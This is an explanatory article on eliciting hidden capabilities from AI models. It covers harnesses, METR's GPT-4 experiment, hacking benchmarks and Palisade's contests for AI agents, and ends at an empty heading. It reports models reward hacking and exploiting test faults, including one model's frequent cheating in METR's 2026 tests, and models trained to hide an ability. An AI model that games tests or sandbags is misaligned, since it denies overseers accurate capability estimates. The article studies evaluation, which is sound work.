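# Adversarial elicitation budgets and bounties for finding hidden AI capability

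## What elicitation is, and what a fixed method can miss

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model's best performance on a task. They may reword the instructions, supply software tools, let the model try again after a failure, or train it further. How well they do this can greatly change the score, and outsiders sometimes find a much better technique after the first results are out. A hidden capability is something a model can do with the right technique but has not shown in testing, whether or not anything conceals it on purpose. To find hidden capabilities before release, developers and governments can pay people to search for such techniques through an in-house team, an open contest, or a bounty for outsiders. An elicitation budget is everything they allot to that search.

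### What the tests are for

Elicitation matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could add to the risk of severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists what these tests usually look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a framework that names in advance certain capabilities it treats as an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons. Developers then use the test results when deciding on safeguards or further development. If testers underestimate a model, the developer may release it with safeguards suited to a weaker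 one.

Testers can't stage a real attack, so they measure risk indirectly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides this work into four steps. The developer first picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model plants in company code each month, and then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. Next, the developer elicits the model's best performance on the proxy and extrapolates to the real setting. Redwood defines the result as an upper bound, a number that the model will not exceed in use. If the elicitation is weak, the measured performance will be too low, and so will the bound extrapolated from it.

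### Lower bounds

A model can do a task if there is at least one technique with which it succeeds. A single success, such as breaking into a server during a test, proves the capability, and later failures don't change that. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with one set of instructions, tools and limits, and somebody with a better set may succeed. Proving that the model can't do the task would require checking every possible technique. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

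This is close to a consensus view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as a lower bound on the worst possible, and concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Security therefore has to cover more than the capabilities testers have seen, and nobody can be certain how much more, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They add that, to assess misuse of a current model, testers have to be better than the likely attackers at finding ways to do harm with it.

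Successes need checking too, because a model may earn credit through a loophole in the task or the scoring, which testers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites one estimate of the length of task a model could handle that fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers discounted such cases. Failure is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability when it follows a long and inventive search by several skilled teams than when it follows an afternoon's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* favours testing against an adversary with limited resources for fine-tuning over one with unlimited resources. No search could show that nobody will ever get more out of a model, but this kind of test can support the more modest claim that nobody with roughly those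 resources is likely to.

### The main levers

Testers have about half a dozen ways to raise a finished model's score. The simplest is prompting, or changing the instructions, for instance by asking the model to plan first or split the task into parts. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a programming environment or internet access. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. It can also run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says the gains from elicitation techniques are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

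Testers can also raise a model's score by letting it try a task many times, or submit several answers, and counting the best. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on all five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) where they measured the effect. They also varied the token budget, the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model may process on a task before the test stops. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with generous limits, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.

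Fine-tuning is the most invasive elicitation method because it changes the model itself, by training it on further examples. In *The elicitation game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability, and on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered it.

### A curve that levels off

An invented example shows how a careful team can go wrong. Say that a test has 40 hacking tasks, and that the developer's framework demands strong safeguards for any model that solves half of them. A team takes one harness and improves it for four weeks, fixing bugs and polishing the prompts. The model solves 8 tasks at the end of the first week, then 12, then 14, then 15. In percentages:

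| Week | Score | Gain on the week before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 2 | 30% | 10 points |
| 3 | 35% | 5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 2.5 points |

Each gain is half the one before it. A simple formula fits all four results exactly, where *n* is the number of weeks:

score(*n*) = 40% × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at 40%, or 16 tasks. The forecast for week five is 38.75%. The team reports that the model's maximum score is 40%, ten points below the threshold, and stops. Then someone tries a harness built on a different idea, and the same model scores 70%, or 28 tasks.

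The formula correctly predicted that the score would approach 40% if the team kept working with its own harness. But all four results came from that one method. Let S(*m*, *e*) be the score that the model reaches with method *m* after effort *e*. The team used four values of S for its own harness to estimate the limit of S for that harness as effort grows. The model's capability is the highest value of S across all methods, and the team could conclude from its four results only that this is at least 37.5%. Another ten weeks of data from the same harness would have made the 40% estimate more precise but would not have helped the team predict the 70%.

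Besides fitting curves, testers read the failed runs, which makes a low score more informative. If the model fails because the harness cut off the end of its instructions, another harness will obviously help, but if it fails because it misunderstands how encryption works, perhaps none will. This judgment still depends on the testers' imagination, since a failure with no obvious remedy may have one that nobody on the team has thought of.

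Even the old method's plateau may be a result of the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a performance curve can flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. They also found a case where changing one setting barely improved performance but changing another did. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points, while letting the model submit repeatedly and counting its best answer raised the pass rate by 14 points.

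Something much like the invented example happened in late 2025 on CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code and data. Researchers at Princeton ran every model through one harness, CORE-Agent, to compare them on equal terms, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from outside the team, had written to them with a better result. The same model scored 78% in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, as the team recounts in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The 78% run cost $87 and the cheaper of the two 42% runs cost $153, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, so heavier spending does not explain the gain. Checking for grading errors by hand then raised the score to 95%, but elicitation played no part in that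 increase, because the model had already done the work and the grader had marked it wrong. The team had assumed that a harness that suits one model will more or less suit another. They were unsure why this assumption failed, but guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Other teams have likewise raised published scores on hacking benchmarks through better elicitation.

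### Local improvement and regime change

The size of a jump in score does not reliably show whether it is a local improvement or a regime change. A local improvement fixes a fault or moves a little further along the curve of an existing method. It can still be large. For example, fixing a bug that crashes half of all runs can double a score without anybody learning a new way to use the model. A regime change comes from a new technique that changes what the model can be expected to do from then on. The literature has no agreed way to tell the two apart, so the three tests below are working definitions written for the cases that follow, not taken from any source.

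A result passes the ceiling test if the gain takes the score above the level at which the old method's curve was flattening out. In the invented example, 70% is clearly above 40%. The test requires several scores from the old method at rising levels of effort, because a single score can't show where the curve flattens.

The carry-over test asks whether the technique helps on tasks that played no part in its development, or with other models. Gains often shrink here. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and revise it twice after playing five of the games. On twenty other games the two revisions added only 2.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the gains on the five practice games overstated the gains on the rest. (Better harnesses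 for these games do exist: *Schema* (2026) reports 34 to 41 points over general coding harnesses with the same models.)

The returns test is whether the technique changes how much further effort raises the score. A fifth week on the old harness would have added 1.25 points to the invented team's score. If a week's work on the new harness raises the score from 70% to 76%, the returns have changed; if the score stays at 70%, the new harness gave a one-time gain. The kind of gain that extra effort brings also matters. McFadyen and colleagues, comparing generations of models, separate reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes) and reliability (how often it succeeds on tasks within its reach). The same division works for techniques. For a dangerous capability, new reach is usually more alarming, though a rise in reliability from one success in twenty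 to one in two would alarm most people as well.

A regime change has to pass all three tests, and the evidence that the CORE-Bench jump does so is incomplete. The gain was large, going far beyond 51%, the best score of any model in the old harness, but nobody had traced a curve for Opus 4.5. The gain also carried over inconsistently, since two other Anthropic models gained 14 and 18 points from the switch while Opus 4.1 lost 9. After hand-checking, only two tasks remained unsolved, so the benchmark had no room left to measure returns.

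### What a search costs, and who does the searching

An elicitation budget includes working hours, computing power, calendar time and model access, and a sponsor cannot freely trade one for another. Searchers need working hours to come up with ideas and study failed runs. Computing power limits how many runs they can do and how long each can last. Calendar time matters separately from working hours because techniques build on one another, so ten people cannot do in one week everything that one person could do in ten weeks. Model access determines which methods searchers can use. They cannot fine-tune a model if they can only send it prompts, and if it refuses dangerous requests, they may not see what it could do if it complied.

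The last part is the number of independent teams. If each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of finding a given technique, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Five teams that start from the same harness and share the same habits may do little better than one team.

Sponsors can organise the search in several ways. A dedicated red team is a chosen group of employees or contractors whose job is to get more out of the model. In the terms of *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, it stands in for the users who would try to do so after release. The sponsor pays for the team's time, whether or not it finds anything, and can trust it with deep access, including the right to fine-tune. A contest opens the search to anyone who enters before a deadline and pays for rank, so the best entry wins even if it beats the previous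 record only slightly.

An elicitation bounty also goes to outsiders, but it pays for a result that meets a condition set in advance, such as a score above a stated level or a technique that achieves one. The more familiar bug bounty, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it, rewards users for reporting vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them. The winner of an elicitation bounty may have found a better way to use the model without finding a flaw in it. If nobody claims the prize, the sponsor keeps the money but learns little, because the technique may not exist or the prize may have been too small to interest the people who could have found it.

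## What further work by one team found in GPT-4 agents and two hacking benchmarks

A developer who knows that tests understate a model's abilities can add a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than its score suggests. The right margin depends on how much more a competent team could get out of the model with moderate extra work. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure this with OpenAI's GPT-4. Its extra work raised the score by eight percentage points, though the true gain may have been zero. That same year, two other teams improved on poor scores published by other researchers by changing the method, and their gains were far larger.

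### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were computer work, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small website, and two were hacking puzzles, but question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and scores had levelled off by that point.

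METR tested four harnesses, each more elaborate than the one before:

- "Basic" had a short prompt and let the model run system commands and Python code.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's own chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- "All tools" added file editing, web browsing, image viewing and aids to structured reasoning, and made the agent more robust.
- "All tools + RM" had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model (RM), which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, then picked one.

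In the basic harness, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 solved 30%. Post-training (the further training a developer gives a model after the main run) therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR's own improvements then raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, but this difference is not statistically significant. Both figures have a margin of error of six points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points.

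METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it. More tentatively, it concluded that once a developer has done this competently, other people can't easily make dramatic improvements to the model's performance.

METR also gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It picked tasks it expected to separate these agents, and it kept some task families only because a related model had solved at least one of their tasks. The set may therefore exaggerate the differences between the agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for raw GPT-4, which probably made the 5% too low. That would inflate OpenAI's 25-point gain but not METR's eight-point gain.

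The reasons the estimates might be too low matter more for the eight points. Few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones, and more easy gains may remain on tasks OpenAI had not been optimising for. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one kind of training, so a team with full access might have achieved much more. METR also had not tried some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

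METR's gains may be zero, so they can't pass the ceiling test, and the work gives no sign of a regime change. It is still some evidence of how large the gains from elicitation might be, because METR measured them on tasks it had not practised on.

### Project Naptime and Meta's benchmark

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024. Two groups of tests concerned memory errors, mistakes in how a program stores data that an attacker can use to crash or misdirect it. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues judged them unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or cyberdefence in their current state.

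Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reported results from a harness called Naptime. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 24% to 76% on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

Meta's testers had shown the model a program's entire source code and asked for a single input that would trigger the fault. The model had to reply in a fixed format with no room for reasoning, and it could not try anything out. Glazunov and Brand let the model work more like a human researcher. In up to 16 steps, it could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for exact calculations, and watch the program in a debugger. Software then checked whether the attempt had worked. Glazunov and Brand also restarted the model many times, because a single run rarely explored more than one hypothesis well.

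The headline figures mix several changes together. Fortunately, Glazunov and Brand ran the same models with Meta's prompt and with Naptime, at equal numbers of attempts. The results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Test | Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory corruption (corrected) | Meta's prompt | 26% | 32% | 32% |
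| Memory corruption (corrected) | Naptime | 32% | 51% | 55% |

Every row uses GPT-4 Turbo, so none of the differences come from a newer model. The corrected gain on the memory-corruption tests is much smaller than the jump from 24% to 76%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's tests, not 24%. Adding a tool that detects crashes more reliably doubled that to 32% on one attempt, with no change to the prompt. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the test programs had an easy way to crash that Meta had not intended. When they removed it, Naptime's score fell from 76% to 55%. The fair comparison at 20 attempts is therefore 32% against 55%.

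On buffer overflows, the Naptime harness raised the score from 2% to 71% on a single attempt. On memory corruption, it added only six points on a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, did slightly worse with Naptime than without it. The benefit there came from repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing from its second ten attempts with Meta's prompt, but it was still improving with Naptime.

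Comparing equal numbers of attempts may somewhat favour Naptime, because one Naptime attempt can take 16 steps. One Naptime attempt on memory corruption scored 32%, the same as 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. But the score with Meta's prompt had stopped rising by 20 attempts, so more computing power would probably not have raised it to Naptime's score for the same number of attempts.

Naptime passes the ceiling test on both groups. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo earned only half marks on the buffer overflow tasks it partly solved, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 50%. Naptime also changed how much a model gained from extra steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory-corruption tests rose from 60% to 76% when it could take 32 steps instead of 16.

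The method worked for some models but not others. On buffer overflows, with 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 2% to 99%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo only went from 19% to 21%. Weaker models had trouble using the tools. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26%, then 72% when explicitly prompted to find and exploit a vulnerability. The gains are unlikely to come from overfitting to the benchmark, because Project Zero had been building Naptime since mid-2023, well before Meta released the tests.

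Naptime greatly improved the scores of models that could use its tools on these tests. Other researchers had already let models use tools in a loop for software work, so the approach was not new. Specialists took about a year to develop Naptime, though they were building a research tool and not just trying to raise a score. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what the results meant in practice. Every test program contained a bug and offered an obvious way to reach it, whereas much of a real researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

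### InterCode-CTF

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle that players solve by finding a secret string, the flag, hidden in a system. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0, or 29%, and another team reached 72 out of 100 with EnIGMA, a harness built around interactive security tools. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They worked at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that later ran hacking contests for AI agents.

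The 95% is 81 tasks out of 85. Turtayev and colleagues had dropped 15 tasks, most because they needed web resources that no longer existed. If those 15 count as failures, the agent has a modest lead over EnIGMA, 81 tasks to 72. The best version also used a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to write the plan. With GPT-4o in every role, the agent solved 79 of the 85, or 92%.

Following GPT-4o alone through the 85 tasks separates the remaining causes:

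| Set-up | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 1 | 26 (30%) |
| Original harness | 10 | 43 (50%) |
| Palisade's final harness | 5 | 79 (92%) |

Nine extra attempts raised the score by 20 points. The new harness raised it by another 42, with half as many attempts. Using a newer model did not help at the start. On one attempt in the original harness, GPT-4o solved only 26 tasks, while the older GPT-4 solved 40.

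Most of the changes were mundane. The original harness cut off the output of each command after 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps, and stopped after ten steps. Agents often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it. Turtayev and colleagues showed the model its full history, raised the limits, installed software it had been trying to use, and made it answer in a strict format. They credit the largest gain to ReAct, a published method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. A more complicated method, which explored several lines of action in parallel, did no better. They also tested the final agent with one change undone at a time. Among the harness settings they tried, the strict format mattered most, and the agent solved eight fewer tasks without it.

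Some of the score may come from memorised answers. The agents sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different puzzle, which suggests that OpenAI's training data included parts of the benchmark. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it still got nine right, though seven of those looked simple enough to guess. Memorised answers would help in any harness, so they can't easily explain a rise from 50% to 92%, but a longer run gives the model more chances to recall one.

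This gain is large but looks like a local improvement. The original harness's two scores, 30% and 50%, don't show where its curve would have flattened, so the ceiling test is inconclusive. The team's harness also worked with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, which solved 71 tasks when it replaced GPT-4o for reasoning and acting. But the team tuned the harness on the same 85 tasks it reported results for, with no separate set to test whether the gain would hold on other tasks. Only four tasks remained unsolved, too few to measure further returns. Turtayev and colleagues, who don't claim a new technique, argue that simple, familiar methods raised the score steadily within weeks, and that earlier testers had therefore missed a capability that was easy to elicit.

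### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains of eight points on METR's tasks and 42 on InterCode-CTF are hard to compare, because a point represents different amounts of improvement on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique.

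Let P(*C*) be the score of a model trained with computing power *C* and tested in the old way, and let P\*(*C*) be its score with the new technique. The compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

P(*g* × *C*) = P\*(*C*)

Suppose a model scores 40% without a new tool and 55% with it. If a model with ten times the training would have scored 55% without the tool, then *g* is 10. The range of 5 to 20 that the AI Security Institute's guide gives for elicitation techniques comes from this 2023 work. A cautious developer could use the top of that range as a safety margin, by asking whether a model with 20 times the training would still be safe to release.

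METR's comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is a rough version of the same idea. It puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at about one model generation, and the gain from METR's own work at perhaps a third of one.

The unit only works if better models get better scores under the old method. With Meta's prompt and a single attempt at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1%, GPT-4 Turbo 2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1%. Since a much stronger model scored barely higher than a weak one, no plausible amount of extra training would have raised the score to Naptime's 71%. The formula would give an enormous value of *g* or none at all, and any value it gave would mostly reflect how badly the prompt suited the task. Testers also can't simply multiply the gains from different techniques. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain may fix the same failure, so using both may help little more than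 using one.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR has also published guidelines for using a model's failed runs to judge how much a moderate effort could improve its performance. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability and can be removed on nearly all tasks with a small fix. For example, the model might refuse the task or wait for a human who isn't there. Testers should correct for every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test, by either fixing the fault and rerunning the task or counting the run as a success.

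A real failure has no obvious remedy, such as when the model loses track of something it read earlier. Testers should try in good faith to overcome such failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but they do not correct any that still occur in the final test.

Tradeoffs fall in between. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Each case is easy to fix, though perhaps no single fix suits every task. Testers may either fix tradeoffs wherever they occur, or work on them with the practice tasks and then accept the final result.

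By these definitions, much of what Palisade fixed was spurious failure, caused by truncated output, missing software, badly formatted answers and a limit that stopped runs too early. Meta's ban on reasoning would also count as a cause. A tester who checked the failed runs against METR's list should have caught most of these problems without inventing anything.

Other cases are harder to classify, because whether a failure counts as real depends on the tools the model has. METR counts difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the model has no alternative, but as a tradeoff when the model could have written code instead. The model could not run code under Meta's prompt, so its errors in exact calculation would have looked like a limit of the model. Naptime supplied Python, so the model could do those calculations in code. METR admits that its categories are informed guesses and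 that it had not tested whether each kind of failure behaves as it expects.

### A weak starting method, or a harder search?

The three teams' results were not proportional to their effort. METR's four harnesses represented roughly a year of development, during which it collected nearly 9,000 human ratings. Palisade's improvements took weeks and gained several times as much as METR's. Project Zero also worked for about a year, but with a broader aim.

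The starting points fit the results much better. METR's basic harness already gave GPT-4 a command line and Python, and let it act, see the result and act again. Meta's models had none of these, and Palisade inherited a harness that kept the model from seeing most of its own work. METR also tried two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic harness. If METR had started from either of them, the same final agent would have shown a larger gain.

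Later comparisons gave similar results. METR now measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early trials in 2025, the commercial coding tool Claude Code showed no major improvement over METR's fairly plain harnesses. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness but under an hour in OpenAI's Codex, though the two sets of tasks differed slightly.

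In February 2026 METR made a more careful comparison with two models, resampling its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simplest harness in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

On CORE-Bench, by contrast, switching Opus 4.5 to Claude Code had nearly doubled its score. The two sets of tasks differ, which confounds the comparison, but the most natural explanation is that METR's harness suited Opus 4.5 and the Princeton team's did not. Like METR, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 comparison of coding harnesses, found only small differences in success rate, of 0 to 8 points for any one model, but the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Among reasonably good harnesses, the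 choice seems to affect token use far more than success.

METR's comparisons have an elicitation problem too, because it had tuned the commercial tools less than its own. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond, which resembles an example on METR's list of spurious failures. METR thought small prompt changes might bring moderate gains. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually chooses a harness for each new model using a small set of practice tasks, and fixes spurious failures there before the main test.

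These results may not hold for the newest models either. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It believes the wording of a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so one harness might now outscore another only because it encourages more cheating. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

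Differences in scoring also explain part of the contrast between the 2024 cases. METR's tasks allowed one submission, while Project Zero and Palisade counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. METR, unlike Palisade, kept its test tasks out of development. A better harness also probably helps less with difficult exam questions, which made up a fifth of METR's weighting, than with hacking puzzles, where the model can try something and see whether it worked. Each of these differences would shrink METR's gain relative to the others, even if all three teams had searched equally well from equally good starting points.

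The quality of the starting method is still the best single explanation. The cases can't show how much a harder search would find from a good starting point, because nobody gave several teams the same well-tuned agent and different budgets. METR's small gain came from one team, which described its own techniques as somewhat idiosyncratic.

METR's guidelines propose a partial remedy. Testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. Ideally, another team then tries. Project Zero and Palisade in effect did this with results that had come without such a declaration, and beat them easily. Even an honest declaration has limits, because METR doesn't ask testers to rule out that another team trying a hundred strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week.

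## Paying outsiders to search, in Palisade's contests and a UK bounty

METR's remedy depends on finding another team willing to try, and paying it. In March 2025 Palisade Research, whose staff had raised the InterCode-CTF score a few months earlier, looked for such teams by opening two public hacking contests to AI agents. The agents did far better than Palisade expected. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) conclude that open contests could complement in-house testing, and they propose elicitation bounties as a cheap way to track what current models can do. Their results support a weaker claim, because in the first contest a commercial coding tool run by Palisade solved as many challenges as the best outside entry.

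### The two contests

Palisade ran the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges for training and competition. The contest lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). To make entry easy, Palisade chose challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to a remote server. It set the difficulty by testing React&Plan, the agent it had built for InterCode-CTF, on older challenges, and aimed for a level at which an AI would solve about half.

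The prize pool was $7,500. A notice on CTFtime, which lists such contests, offered the same pool to human entrants, so the AI teams may not have received all of it.

Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want a high rank they could advertise. None accepted, and most never replied. Petrov and Volkov guess that these companies either have particular customers who don't need public proof or build their reputation elsewhere, such as through bug bounties. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited frontier AI developers accepted. The other outside entrants were a startup and some individuals who had not been invited. The startup's agent, CAI, finished first among the AIs.

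| Agent | Entrant | Preparation | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Startup | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Off the shelf, plus a prompt | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| FCT | Frontier developer | Not reported | 19 of 20 | – |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 17 hours | 19 of 20 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not reported | 18 of 20 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | Not reported | 14 of 20 | – |
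| React&Plan | Palisade | Five weeks, for InterCode-CTF | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

This table follows Palisade's list, which probably leaves out one team. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude in seven hacking competitions that year, also counts eight. Claude placed 30th in this one with 19 solves, which matches the entry called FCT.

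The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days after the first ended. It is a large annual Hack The Box event with a much wider range of challenges. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only CAI's took part. Palisade entered three agents of its own, including one based on the coding tool Aider, which solved three challenges.

### Top 5% or top 13%

CAI came 20th in the first contest. Petrov and Volkov put it in the top 5% because 403 teams had registered. But only 158 teams solved even one challenge, and 20th out of 158 is the top 13%. The other 245 teams may have tried and failed, or they may have signed up and never opened a challenge. A fair ranking would count only the teams that tried, which would put CAI somewhere between the top 5% and the top 13%. The same choice matters in the second contest, where CAI came 859th, roughly the top 11% of the 8,129 registered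 teams and the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

Ranks in the first contest also depended heavily on speed, because teams that solved the same number of challenges were ranked by how fast they were. No agent solved the twentieth challenge. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20, so a team that missed one could place no higher than 20th. CAI took that place as the fastest team with 19 solves. Anthropic's researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished first among the AI teams if it had started on time.

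CAI ranked 859th in the second contest because its developers switched it off after three hours, according to *CAI* (2025). It was 22nd at that point and fell as other teams kept playing for days. The 20 challenges it solved are therefore a lower bound on what it could do. Petrov and Volkov also used this contest to estimate a time horizon, and found that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. That estimate may be low for the same reason.

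### What the crowd added

Four of the seven agents on Palisade's list solved 19 challenges, which Petrov and Volkov say "highlights the power of crowdsourcing". A fair test of that claim would compare the best outside entry with the best the sponsor could do alone. In the first contest, both solved 19. Even if no outsider had entered, Palisade would have learned from Claude Code's result that its forecast of 50% was much too low.

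Preparation time made no visible difference either. The developer of Imperturbable spent 17 hours combining Claude Code with EnIGMA, a harness that had earlier done well on InterCode-CTF. Most of that time went into writing prompts that told the model not to guess flags, to inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and to use tools it found easy. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours. The extra 480 hours or so may have gained nothing, or CAI may have been a much better harness and the contest too easy to show it. We can't tell from the scores, because five of the agents missed no more than two challenges. The contest also scored each agent as a whole, so any difference between two entries could have come from the model rather than the harness.

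Palisade had misjudged the difficulty partly because it relied on one of its weaker agents. React&Plan itself solved 70%, more than planned, and the commercial tool did better still. Other contests that spring were too hard to be informative. Within a month Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the most difficult events of their kind, and it solved nothing in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. To rank techniques, a sponsor needs challenges that some agents solve and others don't, which are hard to choose without already knowing roughly what the best agent can do.

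Cyber Apocalypse was better suited to this and provides the stronger evidence for using outsiders. CAI solved 20 challenges, while Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade had not designed its harness to work with remote machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Palisade's agents also failed most of the about 20 challenges that didn't require it. Still, all of Palisade's entries had a gap that a team with different habits avoided.

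The missing connection was a set-up fault that Palisade could presumably have fixed, so CAI's lead looks like a local improvement. Neither contest offers evidence of a regime change, because nobody measured an agent at several levels of effort and the first contest left no room for further gains. Claude Code's performance carried over poorly, falling from 95% in the first contest to 8% in the second.

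Contests have two advantages over fixed benchmarks. The challenges are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data, which was a concern with InterCode-CTF. Hundreds of human teams also attempt the same challenges, and their results show how hard each one is.

### Later and larger contests

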